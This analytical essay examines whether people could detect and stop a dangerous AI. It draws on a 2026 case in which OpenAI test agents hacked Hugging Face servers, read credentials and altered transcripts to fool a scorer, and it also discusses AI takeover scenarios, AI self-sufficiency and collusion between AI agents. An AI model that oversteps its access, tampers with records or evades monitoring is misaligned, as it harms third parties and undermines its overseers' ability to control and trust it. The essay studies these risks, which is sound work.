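OpenAI also had software that monitors its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company says the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, although OpenAI made the estimate already knowing what to look for. Stephen Casper of Harvard said in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* that the test appeared to be neither well isolated nor well monitored.

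The sceptic can point out that the harm was limited. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, saw some internal data and copied four private code repositories, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that they had tampered with its public models. OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its own systems. OpenAI's staff began stopping the tests on the day they understood the alert of 19 July, and nobody had to cut off the power.

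But these agents were easy to catch. They crashed a service they depended on and interfered with one another. Many already had the answers they needed and carried on because they had misunderstood how OpenAI would score them. They did try to alter the records of their actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts they checked. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents could read 956 secrets in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. An AI that wanted to stay hidden might have looked for those credentials first.

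Luck also played a part. Wijk and colleagues found that the attack was already fading by 12 July, partly because many of the agents had reached the end of their runs. So the case shows that AIs far from godlike can operate outside their developer's control for days, and that people can stop such AIs once they understand what is happening. It is weaker evidence about AIs that try to avoid notice.

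Both companies changed their procedures afterwards. OpenAI now monitors the reasoning of its most capable models whenever they use tools in training or testing, and it has clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It paused some of its training, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. Hugging Face arranged for serious alarms to reach a person within minutes on any day of the week. Axios reported that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

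### Working out who or what is responsible

When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, it knew that AI agents had carried it out but not which model they used. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or an open model without restrictions. In both cases, it assumed that someone was using the agents to attack it, but no one was. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI. Meanwhile, the company whose agents had broken in was asking Hugging Face whether the company's own data was safe.

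OpenAI and Hugging Face worked out where the attack on Hugging Face had come from on 20 July, by comparing evidence. OpenAI's staff had found stolen credentials while investigating an alert of their own, and Hugging Face recognised some of them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. But OpenAI started its search because of what agents were doing to its own network, which was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left that network alone, OpenAI might have taken much longer to suspect its own models.

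Hugging Face used AI in the investigation to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Safeguards on the commercial models it tried first blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one, so it had to use an open model on its own computers.

A mistake about who was responsible did little harm in this case, but it could do a lot of harm in a larger attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called "Robot Insurgency", which RAND ran four times with different players. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. Each group played the president's senior national security advisers and had two hours to recommend a response to a crisis.

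The players first learned that a huge cyberattack on American vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was behind it. One week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents were spreading around the world and had begun to take over factories, for unknown reasons.

The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also deter China from moving against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. A government can't easily mobilise against China while asking for its help. The players did find some measures that made sense in every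 case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

An AI could benefit from confusion even if it weren't clever enough to cause it. If officials blamed the wrong country, they might spend the first week preparing to fight a country whose help they needed. Players in all four groups wanted a private channel to China for discussing a rogue AI, but that channel would have to be set up before the crisis.

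We can't learn from the exercise how long officials would take to find the culprit, because the organisers told the players who it was. Hugging Face found out who was responsible within about a week, helped by OpenAI's willingness to admit it. A government whose own secret AI had escaped might prefer to stay silent.

### Why people hesitate

Even when people know what is wrong, they may not act. The main example in Steve Newman's *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and soon took him back. Newman compares this to pressing an emergency button and then giving in to pressure to undo it. OpenAI's senior employees were about to receive millions of dollars each from a share sale that reportedly valued the company at $86 billion, and Altman's removal would have ended the sale.

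Newman expects similar pressure on anyone who wants to shut down a dangerous AI. Customers and shareholders would know exactly what they were losing, while everyone else would be spared a disaster of unknown size and probability. If the shutdown worked, nobody would see the disaster, and many people would conclude that the shutdown had been unnecessary. NASA's managers launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 despite warnings about the cold. Newman points out that if they had delayed the launch, there would have been no explosion to show that they were right.

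A reader objected in the comments that OpenAI's board failed because it never gave a good reason for dismissing Altman, and that switching off an AI would work if there were a real reason. The reader seems right about the board, which Newman also says failed to explain itself. But the decision to switch off an AI then depends on the earlier steps, because officials who couldn't say what the AI had done, or whose it was, would struggle to convince the people who stood to lose money.

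People also sometimes act before they are certain. American officials issued the June order to Anthropic on evidence that the company disputed. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* mentions that OpenAI had paused another unreleased model after it escaped its test environment and posted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. But a model is much easier to pause when it has no customers.

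False alarms make hesitation more reasonable than it looks in hindsight. Suppose one test in 10,000 goes dangerously wrong, and a monitor catches 99% of those cases but also flags 1% of the harmless tests. In 10,000 tests, it will raise about 100 false alarms and one real one. Staff will learn that almost every alarm is false, and anyone who ignores the next one will probably be right.

The sensible response then depends on what it costs to act. Suppose a company earns $100 million a day from a model. If every alarm stops the model for half an hour while staff investigate, each false alarm costs about $2 million and 100 cost about $200 million, which could be worth paying to catch one serious incident. If every alarm stops the model for a week, the same 100 false alarms cost $70 billion, and the company will look for reasons not to act. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alarms is promising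 because short pauses are cheap enough to use often. It helps less if the only way to stop an AI is to turn off a service that hospitals and banks rely on.

Newman thinks people will put off a costly shutdown, always for some sensible reason, until it is nearly too late. As Hurricane Katrina approached New Orleans in 2005, the mayor resisted ordering everyone to leave until the day before it arrived, and more than 70,000 people didn't get out. A late decision is also harder to carry out well. Newman warned that a company might overlook a copy of its AI when shutting it down in a hurry. On 23 July, OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down everything that used the research model and related models. They then found another version and shut it down on 29 July.

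### What Anthropic's delay bought

Companies also hesitate to stop because their rivals might carry on. If one developer stops and the others don't, it loses customers and the world may be no safer. In September, Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial pressure could lead to a "race to the bottom", and argued that developers had to slow down so that safety work could keep up.

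Two months later Anthropic did slow down a little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees moved from work on more capable models to safety projects. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). He also said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

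Anthropic, a leading AI company, made a real sacrifice by delaying one stage of its work for six weeks without waiting for an emergency. This is some evidence against the most pessimistic view of how people decide, but the delay may have gained very little time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it will postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers can keep finding better methods during the delay and use them when training begins.

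This estimate doesn't cover every purpose of the delay. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay will have been worthwhile even if dangerous AI arrives on almost the same day. But the estimate does suggest that a pause that sounds long can give people hardly any extra time to prepare.

Anthropic is also experimenting with a rule that may do more, under which it will wait 14 days before using each new leading model to help develop the next one. Lifland's group estimates that keeping this rule throughout takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which the group thinks would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. A waiting period has more effect than a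 single late start because it applies to each new model.

Lifland welcomes these steps but thinks people need many years of slower progress to make the risk very small. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants an immediate pause in AI research and an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

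Whoever is right about China, a company acting alone can't pause for much longer than its lead without falling behind. A company three months ahead can wait six weeks and still be first, but if it waited two years, its rivals would overtake it and its caution would no longer have much influence on what they built.

### Whether slowness helps

People who expect a slow takeover often find it reassuring because it would leave more time to respond. This is correct for problems that people are slow to notice. OpenAI stopped the tests in July, about 54 days after the first sighting in May. In that time, a problem that doubles every week grows about 210-fold, while one that doubles every year grows by 11%.

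But people also tend to respond more slowly to slow problems. If a government needs five years to pass and enforce a law, a problem that doubles every year will have grown 32-fold by then. The danger depends on how much the problem grows during the response, so a slow build-up is safer only if the response doesn't slow down just as much.

A slow build-up may also produce smaller incidents that people can learn from, like the one at Hugging Face. Developers who fix the cause of each one should become harder to surprise. But these incidents could make people less alert, because an organisation that has come through twenty of them safely may not take the next one seriously.

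Gradual dependence on AI is the hardest case because there may never be a clear warning. Each month looks much like the last, the service keeps improving, and nobody can name the day when it became dangerous to continue. Suppose each year of waiting carries a 2% chance that it becomes too late to change course. The benefits of AI in any one year could easily seem to justify that risk, but after 30 years the chance that it is too late has reached about 45%.

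If a year of AI's benefits is worth a 2% risk, people could reasonably take that risk 30 times. But the people deciding may not bear the risk. A minister who stays in office for three years is responsible for a risk of only about 6%, but would take all the blame for the disruption if the government acted now.

Since a slow change provides no obvious moment to act, people would have to choose one beforehand. Newman recommends clear criteria for shutting down an AI and an independent body to apply them, like the safety officer who can destroy a rocket that goes off course. To guard against gradual dependence on AI, a law could limit how many of a country's bank loans AIs may approve without human review. People could then see the limit approaching and prepare for it.

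However, the on-call staff on 27 June had a clear warning and still let the test continue. A limit is more likely to work if something happens automatically when AIs reach it. For example, the law could stop banks from giving AIs any more of these decisions until legislators voted to raise the limit. Banks and their customers might well persuade legislators to raise it, but the legislators would at least have to decide openly, while people could still choose differently.

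## How long AIs would depend on human workers

Even if people don't notice a dangerous AI, or notice it and hesitate to act, the AI still needs them to repair power lines, drive trucks and run chip factories.

In a January 2026 essay, Cotra described what it would take for AIs to stop depending on human workers. She proposed the milestone of self-sufficient AI, which could carry on and grow even after every human had died. She considered this more concrete than "artificial general intelligence", a term so loose that people already disagree about whether we have it.

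### What self-sufficient AI requires

Just to keep running, the AIs would need robots that could maintain power stations, grids and data centres, and replace whatever wore out. To grow, they could for a while fit extra copies onto existing chips by making their software more efficient. After that, their robots would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build more data centres, power stations and robots. In the longer run, Cotra adds, they would have to find substitutes for materials that ran short, cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and prepare for rare dangers such as geomagnetic storms. AIs clearly can't do all this today.

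AIs might know how to run a power station but not have enough robots in place to take over if the people running all the real ones died. Cotra expects companies to automate soon after AIs can do the work, because automating chip production would make it faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would hold the AI industry back by more than a couple of years.

RAND's team pointed out that AIs that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy themselves. The limit may be slightly less strict, since AIs with a large stock of spare chips and solar panels might hope to become self-sufficient after people were gone. But they would have to succeed on the first attempt, without human help when something unexpected broke.

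### Forecasts of ten years and fifty

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, differ by decades on when AIs will no longer need humans. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not happen within ten years, and could well be sooner. Lee puts the chance of it happening within twenty years below 10%. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

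Lee's view comes largely from watching robots spread more slowly than he expected. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where Starship's small wheeled robots delivered lunches at four miles an hour. They worked well, so he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He suspects that they needed more engineering and human maintenance than they seemed to, and didn't earn much. Waymo's driverless taxis now work too, but he expects them to take years to replace most human drivers.

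These are good examples of how long ordinary companies take to bring a working machine into wide use. They are weaker evidence about the world Cotra imagines, where AIs become far more intelligent and companies use them to automate software and physical work at the same time. More intelligence would help with the engineering but not necessarily with thin profits, and Lee could identify no technological breakthrough that Starship's robots needed.

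### Hands, brains and repairs

Cotra and Lee both accept that humanoid robots exist but that most are not yet very useful. Cotra leans towards blaming the robots' brains, which AI companies are improving quickly. Lee puts more of the blame on their bodies. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers can't train robots on what a skilled hand feels because they have no sensors that could record it.

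One way to test the two explanations is to have a person steer the robot. If the person can do the job through the machine, the robot's body is good enough and only its control needs to improve. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and that they also perform surgery and build underwater structures by remote control. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks that have no sense of touch.

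This supports Cotra's view on hands, at least for much industrial work, but it doesn't resolve Lee's worry about durability. He contrasts the human body, which can work for decades and heals when cut, with a prototype robot that runs for an hour or two on a battery and breaks after a few days. Suppose AIs need 100 million working robots. If each lasts ten years, factories have to replace 10 million a year, far fewer than the cars they make now. If each lasts a week before needing to be rebuilt or replaced, factories have to handle 5.2 billion a year.

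Lee also thinks companies will often have no reason to buy a humanoid robot. A simpler robot bolted to the factory floor can do most of a job more cheaply, if a person brings it parts and fixes it when it breaks. He expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of many jobs this way and to keep hiring people for the rest. Such a factory could be extremely productive but still stop as soon as its last few workers left.

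### How many robots there are

Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports that manufacturers shipped more than 22,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, almost four times as many as a year earlier. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports that Counterpoint's count for the year had passed 38,000 by the end of September.

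Other counts of humanoid robot shipments differ. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) cites figures from the research firm IDC that imply about 24,000 worldwide in the same half-year. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives a total of about 19,100. In all three counts, China makes most of the robots or Chinese companies lead the market. American companies are far behind. Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred at most in 2025, according to Fortune (2026).

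Few of these robots do work that would help keep an AI running. Counterpoint Research found that more than 60% went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data, and another 19% to jobs such as guiding visitors. Another 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to logistics, about 4,000 robots in total. TechNode's August report put industrial and commercial uses together at more than 70%, but "commercial" might include robots rented out for dance performances. AgiBot's G2 does work on production lines for electronics and car parts, though, and Galbot's robots work in pharmacies.

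The number of robots could grow quickly even from such a small start. The table shows how many years it would take to reach 100 million.

| Robots at the start | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every year | Doubling every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7 | 13 | 27 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 11 | 22 |

Starting with five times as many robots saves only about two years if the number doubles annually. The doubling time matters much more and accounts for a good part of the gap between Cotra's forecast and Lee's. Production has recently doubled about every six months, but Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, consider that trend unreliable because it began with a few hundred machines and people mostly buy them for research and marketing. IDC (2026) forecasts about 510,000 shipments in 2030. If shipments in 2026 total about 50,000, as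 Counterpoint's figures suggest, they would have to double roughly every 14 months to reach that forecast.

Denain and Rivière also asked what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and buyers wanted as many as they could get. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. Suppliers worldwide make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a humanoid needs about six, so factories could make at most 500,000 humanoids a year until suppliers expanded. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think 1.5 to 3 million a year would clearly be achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. They assume human managers and workers run everything, so robots that built other robots could eventually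 speed this up.

Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. This year's shipments are some evidence that he was, but they would be stronger evidence if more of the buyers were factories that reordered because their first robots had lasted.

### Know-how and supply chains

Even with enough dexterous robots, AIs might lack the knowledge to replace human workers. Lee imagines that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things nobody has written down, such as which settings keep a particular machine from failing.

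Cotra replied that AIs could learn this from training on the job, since companies would pay well to automate it. Or AIs might become good enough learners to read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee wondered how much a chip plant would gain by replacing its staff. Cotra and Collier answered that TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most advanced chips, already can't make as many as AI companies want, and that a shortage of trained workers makes it hard to build plants elsewhere.

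The profit motive makes it likely that somebody will try to automate this work, but AIs would then learn it from the people who do it now, and those people would have to cooperate for years. An AI that instead learned by trial and error after a takeover would need the plants to survive its mistakes, and it couldn't easily order spare parts because the suppliers would have lost their staff too.

Chip plants also depend on many industries that have less reason to automate. Companies will spend heavily on a robot that makes AI chips, but perhaps not on one that makes some minor chemical the plant needs. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to fill these gaps, much as AI companies automated coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time by training one kind of system on all of them. If she is right, the number of separate jobs matters much less, but if robots need special training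 for each job, the last few could take a very long time to automate.

### An industry that doubles every year

Once robots can do all the jobs, their numbers may no longer be much of an obstacle. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes an *industrial explosion*, in which automated factories build the machines for more automated factories. This doesn't happen today because new factories need human workers, who can't be manufactured, but robots would remove that limit.

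Binder calculated how fast such an industry could grow, assuming no new technology beyond the AI and robots that replace workers. The full working is in his series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, and it goes as follows:

1. Take the US government's input–output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, such as the steel that goes into a car and the electricity that goes into the steel.
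2. Add the buildings and equipment each industry needs, and how quickly they wear out.
3. Replace every worker with computing power, and every manual worker with a robot body as well, and add the cost of these to each industry's needs.
4. Assume that the industries put everything they don't use up into building more capacity, and find the mix of industries that can grow fastest together.

John von Neumann worked out how to find this maximum. If *x* lists the output of every industry, then

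*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*

where *Ax* is what the industries use up, *Dx* replaces what wears out, and *gKx* is new equipment. *K* records how much equipment each unit of output requires, and *g* is the growth rate.

Suppose an economy's only product is a machine, and 75 machines can make 100 a year. Production uses up 50 of these as parts and materials, and another 5 replace worn-out machines. The remaining 45 join the original 75, so the stock grows at a rate of 45 ÷ 75, or 0.6 a year. With continuous growth, it doubles in about 14 months. If people took half of the 45 for their own use, it would double in about 28 months.

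Binder's results for the whole economy are similar. Each row below adds another cost to the rows above it.

| Costs included | Doubling time with today's working hours | Doubling time with factories running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment and materials, with free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing power | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Poorer ores and a switch from fossil fuels | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
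| Construction and delivery delays | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Some output goes to consumers | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

Robots make little difference because Binder assumes they are cheap. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock, replacing workers paid $30 an hour, would pay for itself in about six weeks. Even if robots and computing power both cost ten times as much, the doubling time with today's working hours would still be only about two years.

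The economy couldn't grow this fast at first, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. Machinery would make up about 17% of output in the fastest-growing mix of goods, compared with 1% now. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that energy production, which is slow to expand, would take about four or five years to double after full automation, and that the next doubling would take roughly half as long.

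Even a small automated sector could soon produce as much as the rest of the economy. Binder estimates that this would take about five years if investors put 13% of GDP into the sector every year, and about twelve if they put in only 0.1%. In the United States, 0.1% of GDP is roughly $30 billion, so a misaligned AI building such a sector in secret would have to hide a project nearly as expensive as the New Carlisle data centre every year. The sceptic is right that people would see the construction, but they might have only a few years to respond.

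### What could slow it down

Ores seem to be a minor obstacle. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even if copper mines needed two or three times as much equipment, growth would barely slow. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that gold and silver might be exceptions, estimating that extracting today's supply from common rock would cost more than the whole economy's output. Manufacturers would use less as the price rose, but electronics need some gold.

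Energy matters more. Oil would largely run out by the time the economy had grown about fourfold. If factories ran day and night, switching to solar power would lengthen the economy's doubling time from 0.9 years to about 1.5, not counting construction delays and consumption. That estimate includes only four hours of battery storage, which Binder agrees isn't enough.

Construction time becomes a bigger problem the faster everything else grows. If all output goes into new equipment but takes *L* years to start working, then

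*g* = *r* · e^(−*gL*)

where *r* is the growth rate without any delay. For *r* = 0.8, which is close to Binder's figure for factories running day and night, this gives:

| Average delay (*L*) | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 10 months |
| 6 months | 14 months |
| 2 years | 22 months |
| 5 years | 35 months |

In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that industry could double every four to eight months if it also dropped the offices and services that exist only for human workers, built cheaper equipment and revived some older production methods. But he assumes that builders match the fastest construction times anyone has shown to be possible and never wait for permits. He also leaves out order backlogs, such as the current years-long wait for transformers.

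Companies can apply for permits in advance, so a five-year wait doesn't have to delay every factory by five years. But if industry doubles every year, they would have to apply today for 32 times as much capacity as exists now, and officials would have to approve it. Binder expects some government to grant approval because the profits would be so large. That seems likely for an ordinary robot factory. It may not be enough for a plant that depends on machines only a few companies make, because those companies' governments can block the sales.

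Advanced chips may be the hardest part to expand. Another reader suggested that chip production would limit all other growth, and Binder replied that it needs too small a share of total equipment to do so. He also said he hadn't studied it in detail and that his tables might hide the problem by counting chips within a larger industry. Money is probably the wrong measure here because, as Lee objected, the tables show what a chip plant buys but not how long it takes someone to learn to run it.

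Economists who expect slower growth mostly doubt that automation will be complete. In a preliminary paper, Jones and Tonetti find that the jobs people still do act as "weak links" that limit output even when machines do most of the others. In their model, faster growth makes output only 4% higher by 2040 than it would otherwise have been, and 19% higher by 2060. Growiec's *Automation, Partial and Full* also finds that scarce human work limits growth, but only until machines can do whole tasks without it. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate. These results are consistent with each other, but they leave open how long the last human jobs will take to automate, which is also where Cotra and Lee disagree.

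Binder thinks the last jobs would cause little delay. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers replaced by robots elsewhere could do it, so production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. Office workers would have to retrain as miners or electricians, and many would have to relocate. But if he is even roughly right, industry could double four times while still depending completely on people, so rapid growth would be weak evidence that AIs could survive alone.

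### Routes other than robots

Cotra thinks AIs could become self-sufficient without building millions of robots. A very intelligent AI in a data centre might direct people and robots in biology laboratories to make tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She imagines these machines multiplying within hours, like bacteria, from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. She finds it hard to be confident that this is very unlikely.

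Lee accepts that a clever enough AI would probably find something, but thinks it could take decades. Aeroplanes outdo birds in many ways, he says, but engineers still have no idea how to build a machine that is as efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. Hotz and Yudkowsky disagree in much the same way about how far intelligence can replace experiments. Whoever is right, people would have to do much of the early laboratory work, so AIs taking this route would also depend on them at first.

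### Ruling people who still do the work

AIs don't have to be self-sufficient to take over. Cotra thinks they could plausibly keep firm control of the world while people still did essential physical jobs. Human rulers have always depended on their subjects for food and soldiers, as the British did in India.

In the debate with Lee, Cotra described workers wearing head cameras and earpieces, with an AI telling them what to do. The AI would supply the expertise, so they wouldn't need to know how a chip plant works. Lee agreed that this could become possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost, though he hoped people wouldn't put up with it.

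Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly get by with a few thousand human workers if millions of robots did the rest. Lee thinks they would need far more, perhaps tens of millions, because the work is spread around the world. Someone has to be at a particular mine in Chile when its machines need help, and others have to climb telephone poles or crawl under buildings to connect cables. Lee's objection is strong for an economy like today's. But AIs that cared only about their own survival could manage with fewer products and might move production closer together, though that would take time and many workers.

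The arrangement might not look like forced labour at first. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AIs to design the first good general-purpose robots and manage the people who build them. Binder thinks factories might hire more people during the early boom. Someone could take a well-paid job assembling robots under an AI manager without knowing or caring what the robots are for.

As long as AIs need human workers, those workers can refuse to work. A strike by electricians and truck drivers could shut down data centres that no government had managed to close. But the strikers would have to agree on what was wrong and go without electricity and deliveries themselves, while an AI that controlled their pay and communications tried to divide them. The AI could also replace individual workers much more easily than the whole workforce.

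This dependence also would not protect everyone. If AIs needed 50 million workers, they would need about 0.6% of the people alive today. Those workers would need farmers, doctors and teachers, so the AIs might have to keep several times as many people alive, but they would have no such reason to protect everyone else.

Cotra guesses that sustaining the world's AIs now takes tens of millions of people. She wants someone to map which jobs those people do and track how quickly the number falls. AIs that needed 10 million workers would have to recruit or coerce one in 800 of the world's roughly 8 billion people. If they needed only a thousand workers, that would drop to one in 8 million, and a strike by everyone else would no longer stop them.

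## Whether rival AIs would protect people from one another

Even AIs that no longer needed human workers might leave people alone if they were busy with each other. Hotz expected this because he doubted that AIs could trust one another enough to unite. People who say that AIs "will compete" usually hope that rival AIs will restrain each other, as great powers sometimes do, so that none can take over. They also hope that people can side with whichever AI offers the best terms. The corresponding fear is that AIs will find it easier to combine with each other than with us, and will divide up what people own.

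Much of the argument has been about whether AIs could cooperate, but what they would do to people if they couldn't is just as important.

### Programs that read each other's code

The standard model of how cooperation fails is the prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as Salib and Goldstein's game between people and AIs. Two players each decide, once and without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. These are the payoffs to one player:

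| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

As in that game, both players defect, and each gets 1 instead of 2.

Unlike people, programs can show each other their code before they play a Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2014) studied what programs could do with this ability. The simplest idea is a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, but a trivial difference in the code is enough to prevent cooperation. A better program, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. No opponent can exploit FairBot, provided its proofs are sound.

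It is hard to see what two FairBots would do to each other. Each seems to be waiting for the other to commit itself, so one might expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. In fact they cooperate, for the following reason:

1. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If a proof of P exists, both FairBots will find it and cooperate, so P will be true.
3. Step 2 follows from the programs' code, so it is itself provable.
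4. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, whenever "if P is provable, then P is true" is provable, P is provable too.
5. So a proof of P exists, and both FairBots find it and cooperate.

This version assumes the programs can search through proofs of any length. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proved that programs with a limit on proof length also cooperate once the limit is high enough, even if different people wrote them differently. He had asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists the FairBot question, and without a hint they all got it wrong at first.

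Barasz and colleagues preferred a less generous program, PrudentBot, which cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against programs that cooperate with everyone. This is worrying for people, who can't share the code behind their own decisions. Two AIs that worked like PrudentBot could cooperate with each other and still exploit anyone who trusted them unconditionally.

However, an AI can't be sure that the code it was shown is the code that runs. An AI that planned to defect could show its rival a copy of FairBot and run something else. Barasz and colleagues themselves call the "perfectly reliable exchange of source code" artificial. The behaviour of today's AIs also depends on billions of weights, and nobody knows how to prove much about them, even when they are genuine.

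*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's real code. Analysing that code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. Language models may do better, since *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) found that they write programs that examine an opponent's code and adapt to it. But reasoning well doesn't guarantee cooperation, and *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* cites research in which stronger reasoners defected more readily in games played only once.

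AIs might solve the problem with chips that certify which program they are running. Or they might build a new AI together, watching each other at every step, and have it enforce their agreement. Both methods require hardware that each side trusts, which rogue AIs on stolen computers would probably lack. People design the chips, so for now they have some control over how easily AIs could prove things to one another.

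Larger groups would also have to agree on how to share what they took. Suppose three AIs can divide 100 units however any two of them choose. If A and B take 50 each, C can offer B 60 and keep 40. A can then offer C 50. This can continue indefinitely, because the AI left out can always offer one of the others more. Reading each other's code doesn't give them a way to settle on one split.

AIs could in principle cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma by proving things about each other, but nobody has shown that real AIs could do this. They may not need such proofs, since companies fix prices and governments form alliances without them, mostly because they expect to deal with each other again.

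### What AI agents do when they compete

Researchers have tested this most thoroughly with price-setting. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms. The agents had to maximise long-run profit, and after each round they saw both prices and their own firm's sales. They couldn't send each other messages, and nobody suggested that they cooperate. The experiment used two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of 300 rounds for each.

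Each unit cost 1 to make. Firms competing normally would have charged about 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both would have charged 1.92. The agents charged about 1.69 on average when their instructions mentioned undercutting, and considerably more when the instructions stressed protecting profits instead. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-focused version with GPT-5.2, and the average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

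The agents seem to have kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. When the researchers restarted a run from an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent set higher prices than it otherwise would have.

This kind of cooperation can be fragile. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, ran a similar market with agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1 and varied who was competing:

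| Agents in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted one | 10% |
| One agent with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One larger model and one smaller one | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

In the experiment, differences in aims and information made it harder for the models to work together, but a difference in ability didn't. The larger model led and the smaller one followed. This gives less reason to hope that unequal AIs will be unable to cooperate, although these models were only moderately unequal.

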